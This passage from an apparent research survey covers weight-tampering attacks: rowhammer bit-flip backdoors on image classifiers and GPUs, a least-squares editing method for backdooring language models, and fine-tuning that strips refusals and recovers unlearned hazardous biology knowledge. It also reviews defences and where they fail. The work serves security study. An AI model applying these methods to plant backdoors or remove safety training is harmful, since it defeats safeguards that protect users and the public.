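On chip B, Tol's attack flipped about 30 bits for every one it targeted. The network's accuracy hardly fell, averaging 91.8% across the three chips, but the trigger worked on only about 63% of images. Unintended flips did more damage to the floating-point network, where they can hit exponent bits. On the smaller ResNet-20, the one-flip attack still worked well on chip A, but on chip C accuracy fell to 64.2% and the attack's success rate was 66.7%.

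Roy and colleagues make the unintended flips part of the attack. They map every flip that hammering produces in each page of memory, apply all the flips from a memory page to a page of weights in software, and measure the result. They then choose the placements that most raise the attack's success rate while keeping accuracy above a set minimum. The method searches only among changes that the chip can make, without gradient training of the weights. On an 8-bit ResNet-20, it gave about 90% success and 85.4% accuracy, averaged over the three chips, with 70 to 86 flips in 13 to 16 pages.

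The comparison comes from the inventors of a competing method, though they gave every attack the same map of weak cells, trigger size and trigger position. Much of the attacks' success also comes from the trigger. With the weights unchanged, the trigger sent 62% of images to the target class on the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 49% on the floating-point version. On chip B, the bit flips raised these figures to 95% and 90%.

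### A backdoor that survives the victim's training

Rowhammer changes only the copy of the weights in memory, so reloading the file removes the backdoor. *DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by attacking while the victim is fine-tuning a public network for a new task, so that the victim saves the altered weights along with the legitimate ones. This is a borderline case of a weight attack because training is still under way, but the attack does not change the training data.

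The attacker knows the public network that the victim started from but not the victim's current weights. Cai and colleagues therefore fine-tune five copies of the public network and look for bit flips that help the backdoor in all five. They restrict the search to the three lowest exponent bits, which fine-tuning seldom changes. Flipping one of these multiplies or divides the weight by 2, 4 or 16, which is enough to affect the network's behaviour without ruining it. The victim's training gradually weakens the backdoor, so the attacker repeats the process in several rounds. The first round usually takes the most flips, and later ones often need only one or two.

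| Network and new task | Flips | Success, trigger alone (%) | Success, trigger and flips (%) | Accuracy without flips (%) | Accuracy with flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 19 | 18.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 46.6 | 97.8 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 11 | 53.5 | 95.8 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 49 | 58.6 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
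| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 1.5 | 97.0 | 85.8 | 85.5 |

The backdoor's average success rate is 97.8%. Cai and colleagues continued the victim's fine-tuning after the attack, making ten more passes through clean data on ResNet-18 and one on the transformer, and success fell by at most 1.3 points. The backdoor is less reliable if the victim's model is trained differently from the attacker's copies. Success on the house-number task fell to 58% when the victim used another optimiser and a higher learning rate.

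Having less data also weakens the attack. The attacker normally has 5% of the victim's dataset. With 3%, success stayed above 95% on both networks that Cai and colleagues tested, but with 1% it fell to 47.8% on ResNet-18 and 40.2% on the transformer. The networks' ordinary accuracy didn't change. Training small triggers on unrelated photographs also made them less reliable without reducing ordinary accuracy.

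Cai and colleagues carried out the attack on two machines with different generations of memory, and more than 99% of the bit flips they attempted succeeded. Both machines fine-tuned the network on the main processor. For graphics cards, where most training takes place, the researchers only simulated the flips in software.

### Graphics cards

A separate graphics card has its own memory, and attacking it requires different techniques. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated rowhammer on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card also available in the cloud. According to *GPUThor* (2026), this was the first such result on NVIDIA cards, and the attackers used it to lower the accuracy of neural networks, an easier goal than planting a backdoor. Early attacks on graphics cards produced far fewer bit flips than attacks on main memory, but *GPUThor* reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as its predecessors.

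Graphics processors built into the same chip as the main processor usually share its memory, so an attacker on the main processor can reach the weights of a network running on the graphics processor. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) used this route on an Intel machine to plant backdoors in three networks trained on CIFAR-10, each tested with its weights stored as 8-bit integers and as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Success rates ranged from 84.4% to 90.2%. Accuracy fell by between half a percentage point, on the 8-bit VGG-16, and 11 points, on the floating-point ResNet-50. The attacks flipped between 70 and 1,701 bits, including unintended flips.

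### Stating the attacker's budget

*A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) objects that the standard bit-flip attack sets no budget for the attacker, which is a particular problem when the attack is physical. The rowhammer results suggest that a limit on the number of flips would be an incomplete budget. A limit low enough to exclude the 1,701 flips that *BridgeHammer* made on a real machine could still allow the 44 flips that TBT requires, although the memory Tol tested could produce only one of them.

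A more useful budget would also include the number of pages, the positions and directions of the flips possible on a given chip, and time. Tol and colleagues needed 94 minutes to map 128 MB in advance and about 0.4 seconds per flip during the attack. At that rate, ten flips take about four seconds and 1,475 take about ten minutes. In those ten minutes, the victim may reload the model or notice the activity.

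Published flip counts don't all measure the same thing. Some give the flips an attacker would like to make, others the flips an attacker aimed for and achieved, and a few include everything that changed:

| Attack | Flips | Done on hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer of ResNet-20 | 2,238 | No. The tested memory could supply 1 |
| TBT on ResNet-20 | 44 | No. The tested memory could supply 1 |
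| Bai and colleagues, one image | 5.57 on average | No. Assumes that any bit can flip |
| Tol and colleagues, ResNet-20 | 10 | Yes, with further unintended flips |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | Roy and colleagues ran it on three chips, with unintended flips and weaker results |
| Cai and colleagues | 11–49 | Yes in main memory, counting intended flips. Imitated in software on a graphics card |
| Roy and colleagues, 8-bit ResNet-20 and VGG-16 | 70–434 | Yes, counting all flips |
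| Wang and colleagues, *BridgeHammer* | 70–1,701 | Yes, counting all flips |

Most of the lowest counts leave out unintended flips. Some early warnings about rowhammer were also based on simulation. Tol and colleagues point out that Hong and colleagues only simulated their 2019 attack.

### Defences against altered bits

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits. Common schemes repair one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two, so an attacker has to flip more bits within the same block. Li and colleagues say that error-correcting memory makes rowhammer harder but remains uncommon in consumer machines. Tol and colleagues cite earlier work that got around it in main memory, and *GPUThor* calls it an insecure defence for graphics cards, although NVIDIA recommends it as the main one.

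Another defence compares the weights' checksum with that of a trusted original before the network is used. Wang and colleagues tested this against *BridgeHammer* with SHA-256, a standard function for computing checksums. The check detected the altered weights and took 2.4 milliseconds for the smallest network, with 262 KiB of weights, and 206 milliseconds for one with 24.3 MiB. It ran once, just before the network began answering queries, so it wouldn't catch a later flip. Repeating the check could catch later flips, but the time per check grows in proportion to the size of the network. At the same speed, a language model with 16 GB of weights would take about two minutes per check.

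Checks with lower overhead cover fewer bits. One method, RADAR, stores checksums of only the most significant bit of each weight. Tol and colleagues say their attack could avoid those bits, and estimate that protecting every bit would slow ResNet-20 by up to 40%.

Defences that try to limit the effect of a flip tend to fail once the attacker knows about them. Weight reconstruction, which spreads the effect of a changed weight over others, cut the success of Tol's attack on a ResNet-32 from 91% to 33%. When the attacker included the defence in the training loop, success rose to 94%, with 89.5% accuracy. Cai and colleagues tested a rule that forces every weight back into its layer's original range. Success fell to 18% on VGG-16 and 62% on ResNet-18, but an attacker who allowed for the rule brought success back above 91% on both. The attacker then needed 52 flips instead of 19 on VGG-16, and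 46 instead of 15 on ResNet-18.

Changing how the network stores its weights can do more, because it limits the changes an attacker can make. A ResNet-32 with one-bit weights fills only 65 pages, so an attacker limited to one flip per page can make at most 65 flips, which Tol and colleagues found too few for a backdoor. However, one-bit weights lower accuracy even without an attack. Piece-wise clustering, which had not stopped the attacks of Bai and colleagues, held Tol and colleagues' attack to 43% success when accuracy stayed near 90%. The attacker could reach 98% success only by reducing accuracy to 10%, which any user would notice.

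The operating system can also keep weights out of pages that contain weak cells. Roy and colleagues tried this on chip B with ResNet-20. Accuracy returned to 91%, and attack success fell to what the trigger achieves without any flips, 62% for the 8-bit network and 49% for the floating-point one. The defender needs a complete map of the weak cells and can't store weights in any page that contains one, which rules out 7.1% of the pages on chip A and 60.9% on chip C. Roy and colleagues suggest excluding only the pages with the most weak cells, which would leave more memory for weights, but they haven't tested whether an attacker could succeed using the weak cells that remain.

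## Language models whose weights the attacker can rewrite freely

An attacker who downloads an open-weight language model, one whose developer has published the weights, can change them without finding weak memory cells or limiting the number of bit flips. Changing a billion weights carries no penalty in itself, so the main objection to fine-tuning no longer applies, but the changed model still has to be good enough for the attacker's purpose. Fine-tuning is one of the strongest attacks researchers have tested for undoing safety training, and it can leave most of a model's general ability intact. In a 2024 comparison of methods for planting a backdoor, fine-tuning damaged the model far more than direct editing did, but the editing method used general text that fine-tuning was not given.

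### Planting a backdoor by least squares

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who adds a backdoor to a clean public model and passes it on as a good general-purpose model. (This is a different team from the one behind the one-flip rowhammer attack.) Victims may use the model for anything, so the edit must not harm its performance on tasks the attacker never considered.

The method comes from model editing, which corrects single facts in a language model without retraining it. Each layer of the model contains a small feed-forward network, and model editors treat that network's last weight matrix, $W$, as a memory. A list of numbers $k$, called a key, represents the text so far, and the matrix returns a value $v = Wk$ that influences the next word. The attacker wants to change $W$ so that keys from text containing the trigger return values that lead to the target answer,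 while all other keys return the same values as before.

Let $K$ hold the keys from ordinary text and $V$ their values, and let $K_b$ and $V_b$ hold the keys from text with the trigger and the values the attacker wants for them. The attacker looks for the change $\Delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta} \; \lVert (W+\Delta)K - V \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_b - V_b \rVert^2.$$

Before the edit, $WK = V$, so the first term is just $\lVert \Delta K \rVert^2$, the total effect of the change on ordinary text. The constraint is therefore a soft one. The attacker may disturb ordinary text but pays for doing so, and nothing limits how many weights change. Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution:

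$$\Delta = R K_b^{\top}\big(C + K_b K_b^{\top}\big)^{-1}, \quad \text{where } R = V_b - W K_b \text{ and } C = K K^{\top}.$$

$R$ is the gap between the wanted values and the current ones, and $C$ records which features ordinary text uses most.

Suppose keys have two features, and ordinary text uses the first heavily and the second rarely, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trigger's key is (1, 3), and a typical ordinary key is (1, 0). The formula gives the trigger 90% of the wanted change and the ordinary key only 0.1%. A gradient-style step, which is a multiple of the trigger's key, would give the ordinary key 9% of the wanted change if it were scaled to have the same effect on the trigger.

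Fine-tuning that converges to a minimum has a similar factor, the $H^{-1}$ that appeared earlier in explaining why fine-tuning stays close to the original weights. But $H$ reflects only the clean examples in the training data, whereas an attacker can estimate $C$ from any text.

Direct editing also uses gradient descent, to find the values $V_b$ that make the target answer most likely. The full method adds a matching term for clean examples of the attacked task and spreads the change over three layers. It alters about 31 million of GPT2-XL's 1.5 billion weights and 200 million of GPT-J's 6 billion.

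### What fine-tuning lost in the 2024 comparison

In the main test, the backdoor makes the model label any film review that contains the trigger as negative. Li and colleagues compared their edit with fine-tuning, fine-tuning of only the first few layers, and logit anchoring. To measure side effects, they tested the changed models on an unrelated task, answering questions about a passage of text.

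| Attack | Samples of the attacked task | GPT2-XL: success (%) | GPT2-XL: question answering (%) | GPT-J: success (%) | GPT-J: question answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.5 | – | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 15 | 73.7 | 33.4 | 95.0 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 67,349 | 99.3 | 31.6 | 99.5 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning, first few layers | 15 | 91.2 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
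| Fine-tuning, first few layers | 67,349 | 99.8 | 37.9 | 99.1 | 41.4 |
| Logit anchoring | 15 | 54.7 | 34.6 | 90.1 | 36.7 |
| Logit anchoring | 67,349 | 99.8 | 33.4 | 100.0 | 44.1 |
| Direct edit | 15 | 100.0 | 44.3 | 100.0 | 55.5 |

The edit succeeded every time and lowered question-answering scores by at most 0.2 points. It took two minutes on GPT2-XL, while fine-tuning on the full dataset took over two hours.

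More data made the fine-tuned backdoors reliable but did little for question answering. On GPT2-XL, question-answering performance was slightly lower than with 15 samples. The extra samples were all film reviews, so nothing in the training penalised changes that harm other tasks. Li and colleagues blame the damage on how extensively fine-tuning updates the model. The number of changed weights explains at most part of the damage, since training only the first few layers helped on GPT2-XL but barely helped on GPT-J.

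The comparison also gave the edit an advantage in data. Li and colleagues present 15 samples as all the attacker needs, but they took $C$ from stored statistics on 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Such text is free, so this is no obstacle in practice, but it means that the edit used general text while the fine-tuning baselines used only data from the attacked task. Logit anchoring could have used the same general text to keep the model's outputs from changing, which would have made the test fairer.

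The small sample also disadvantaged fine-tuning. All its clean reviews were positive, so a model trained on them could learn to label every review positive unless it contained the trigger. Fine-tuned GPT2-XL scored 50.9% on ordinary reviews, about what a model gets by giving them all the same label. Li and colleagues recognised this risk for their own method and used only five of the clean reviews in the edit.

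Backdoors made by editing also survived retraining better. After retraining on the full set of clean reviews, the edited backdoor still worked on 100% of inputs in GPT2-XL and 89% in GPT-J, while backdoors fine-tuned on 15 samples fell to 22% and 0%. But the edit depends on wording. Its success rate dropped to 61% and 58% when users asked for the answer "Bad" instead of "Negative".

Li and colleagues repeated the attack on three newer models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It succeeded at least 91% of the time and lowered accuracy on the attacked tasks by at most about 3%. They acknowledge that they tried only simple tasks and triggers.

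Backdoors can take up far fewer weights than this. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed roughly 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.8 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. A trigger then produced the exact short output the attacker wanted. The changed model's most likely next word matched the original's at every position tested, but the test covered only eight prompts, and Tanveer cautions that other inputs could show a difference. On the same kind of test, a backdoored GPT-2, a much smaller model, had a shift in next-word probabilities about 61,000 times as large as Phi-2's.

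### Optimising weights, inputs or activations

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and some also try to remove hazardous knowledge, a process called unlearning. An attacker who has a copy of the model and wants to misuse it privately can try to reverse either.

"Optimisation-based" is an ambiguous label here, because the attacker can optimise three different things. If $L(w, x, \delta)$ measures how far the model is from giving the answer the attacker wants, with weights $w$, input $x$ and a disturbance $\delta$ to its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), the three problems are

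$$\min_{x'} L(w, x', 0), \qquad \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(w, x, \delta), \qquad \min_{w'} L(w', x, 0).$$

An input attack searches for text $x'$, which can't change in small steps because it is made of separate words or word fragments. An attack on the activations can use ordinary gradient descent but has to add its disturbance each time the model runs. A weight attack, the third problem, is usually carried out by fine-tuning. Anyone who can send text to a model can try an input attack, but the other two normally require a copy of the model.

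Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared input attacks with tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove hazardous biology knowledge, which gave 65 models at different stages of unlearning. They then ran five input attacks and six tampering attacks on these models. Two of the tampering attacks disturbed the activations, one removed weights, and three fine-tuned the model.

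The table shows the best version from each unlearning method. The hazard test is multiple-choice, and guessing scores about 25%. The last two columns describe the models before any attack, with the conversation score rescaled to 100.

| Unlearning method | Hazard test: no attack (%) | Hazard test: best input attack (%) | Hazard test: best tampering attack (%) | General knowledge (%) | Conversation |
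|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 78 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 13 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 68 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 71 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 71 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 76 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 76 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 12 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 | 78 |

Input attacks recovered at most 14 points, while tampering recovered more than 30 against every method except TAR. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and resisted all but one of the nine fine-tuning runs, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

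On 64 of the 65 models, the better of full and low-rank fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single gradient step raised the hazard score by more than 25 points. One step can hardly teach a model that much biology, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights.

Fine-tuning also took the least compute of the attacks that used gradients. Che and colleagues count at most 16 passes through the model for fine-tuning, compared with 600 forward and 600 backward for the attacks on activations and thousands for the input searches guided by gradients. The limit of 16 is too low, because their list of settings includes fine-tuning runs of up to 50 steps, but the ranking stays the same.

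Some features of the design favoured the weight attacks. Che and colleagues required each input attack to find one piece of text that worked for every question, which is harder than finding a separate text for each. A changed set of weights applies to every question automatically. Input attacks also keep improving. Fine-tuning matched or exceeded the input attack on 64 of the 65 models, but on 60 when the input attack was a private one from the UK AI Security Institute.

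In a second experiment, on nine models with different refusal training, fine-tuning beat the best of five input attacks on eight models. The exception was a model already trained to comply with any request. Fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a commercial input attack that spreads over several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning is therefore a strong option that needs few resources for an attacker with the weights, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what other attacks can achieve.

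### Fine-tuning with a limit on lost ability

Che and colleagues measured the general ability of the defended models but not of the attacked ones. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if the model retains its general ability. They tested nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which came with published defences. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, and the ninth disturbed the model's internal representation of the input.

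For every pair of attack and model, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the one that solved

$$\max_{h} \; S(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(h) \ge 0.9\, U_0,$$

where $h$ is the combination of settings, $S$ is harmfulness after the attack, $U$ is the score on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning) and $U_0$ is that score before the attack. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer was.

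This search consists of ordinary fine-tuning runs, with an explicit limit on how much ability the model may lose but none on how much its weights may change. The fine-tuning settings are also adjusted for each case. Bai and colleagues did this for their own attack in 2021 but did not describe doing it for fine-tuning.

Every model had at least one attack that raised harmfulness above 0.74 within the limit. These are the averages over all 21 models for the malicious fine-tuning attacks:

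| Fine-tuning attack | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, strongest variant | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 0.81 |
| Backdoor variant | 0.79 |
| Multilingual variant | 0.76 |
| Style variant | 0.76 |

Restricting fine-tuning to a low-rank change made the attack almost no less effective. On models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the attack on internal representations was noticeably less effective than fine-tuning. Two other forms of fine-tuning, which used harmless data, also weakened the models' refusals, but much less. On the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmfulness averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious attacks.

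The few larger models tested were no harder to attack than smaller ones. Low-rank fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

When Hossain and colleagues chose settings for harmfulness alone, with no limit on lost ability, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with harmful requests but gives poor answers. It resembles the image classifiers that gave the target class for every input.

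### Defences that reduce general ability

Only some defences made the models harder to tamper with, and those mostly did so by making them less capable. The published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case harmfulness 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but before any attack it scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the original. Part of that loss arose because the model often wrote out an answer without the letter the test required, but it still scored only 24% under a more lenient grader.

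Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. No defence withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's ability. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' ability scores from around 40% to below 10%, but average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

Defences did better against a limited attacker. When the attack used less training and mostly harmless data, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings. Against full-strength low-rank fine-tuning, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 with every defence in the same test. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could enforce such limits on training and data, but nobody can enforce them on a downloaded copy.

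*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar gap between published claims and independent tests. Developers of defences often report resistance to harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers test these defences, the best last only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences against fine-tuning can also fail against attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

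Developers rarely publish tests of open-weight models under adversarial fine-tuning. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it this way before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such tests necessary before any open-weight release.

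### General ability in the place of clean accuracy

Checking a language model's general ability after an attack serves much the same purpose as checking a classifier's clean accuracy, because it rules out attacks that succeed only by breaking the model. Attackers have different reasons to preserve that ability. In the backdoor attack of Li and colleagues, as with a replaced image classifier, lost ability could alert the person who receives the model. An attacker who removes a model's refusals for private use has nobody to deceive but needs the ability for the misuse. That attacker might accept a model that could no longer write code, if its other skills survived. The 10% limit in *TamperBench* is therefore a convention for comparing attacks and doesn't mark the point at which a model stops being useful.

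General ability is also harder to measure in a language model. A classifier has one task, so its test set covers most of what its users will notice, but a language model has countless tasks, and researchers have to rely on a few tests to represent them. These tests can disagree. In Che and colleagues' results, the GradDiff model scored 52% on general knowledge, against 64% for the original, while its conversation score fell from 78 to 13. Likewise, an attacked model that recovers its score on a multiple-choice hazard test can still read a question and choose an answer, but it may not be able to explain anything coherently.

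Hossain and colleagues use MMLU-Pro alone to limit how much ability the model may lose. They justify this by noting that when its MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores on four other tests, of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding, also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. But the limit works only if the other abilities survive whenever the MMLU-Pro score does, and these figures don't show that. They also used only 560 questions, so a score of 45% is uncertain by about two points, while the permitted loss is 4.5 points. Asking the same questions before and after the attack reduces this uncertainty, but a search over 40 runs will sometimes pick one that passed by luck.

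The limit is also relative to each model's starting score. An attack on the TAR model counts as preserving ability if the score stays above about 16%. CTRL and T-Vaccine had already reduced their models' scores to below 10%, so staying within the limit guarantees almost no ability in those models, and a high harmfulness score is weak evidence that they could help anyone do harm.

### Whether a small dataset is enough

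Small datasets do seem to be enough to remove refusals. Che and colleagues never used more than a few hundred examples. In *TamperBench*, the strongest attack trained only on harmful examples, with no equivalent of the auxiliary images, and the model still kept at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score in the selected runs. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defences, cites earlier work in which a single unlabelled prompt was enough to remove a model's refusals while preserving its usefulness.

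In the backdoor experiments of Li and colleagues, fine-tuning reduced the model's question-answering score by between a quarter and a third, whether it used 15 samples or 67,349. This seems to contradict the results in *TamperBench*, but one likely reason for the difference is the task. A model that refuses a request can often already answer it, so the attacker only has to change whether it responds, whereas a backdoor requires a new link between a trigger and an answer. Another likely reason is the choice of settings. Hossain and colleagues chose among 40 runs and discarded those that did too much damage, while Li and colleagues describe one group of settings for each amount of data. Li and colleagues also used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are older and weaker than most of the models in *TamperBench*.

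The number of examples therefore matters less than what they cover and how hard the attacker trains. Fine-tuning on the 67,349 film reviews didn't preserve the model's question answering, but the edit's use of statistics from general text apparently did. Adding the same general text to the fine-tuning data, and tuning the settings for each model, would show how much of the edit's advantage came from its data.
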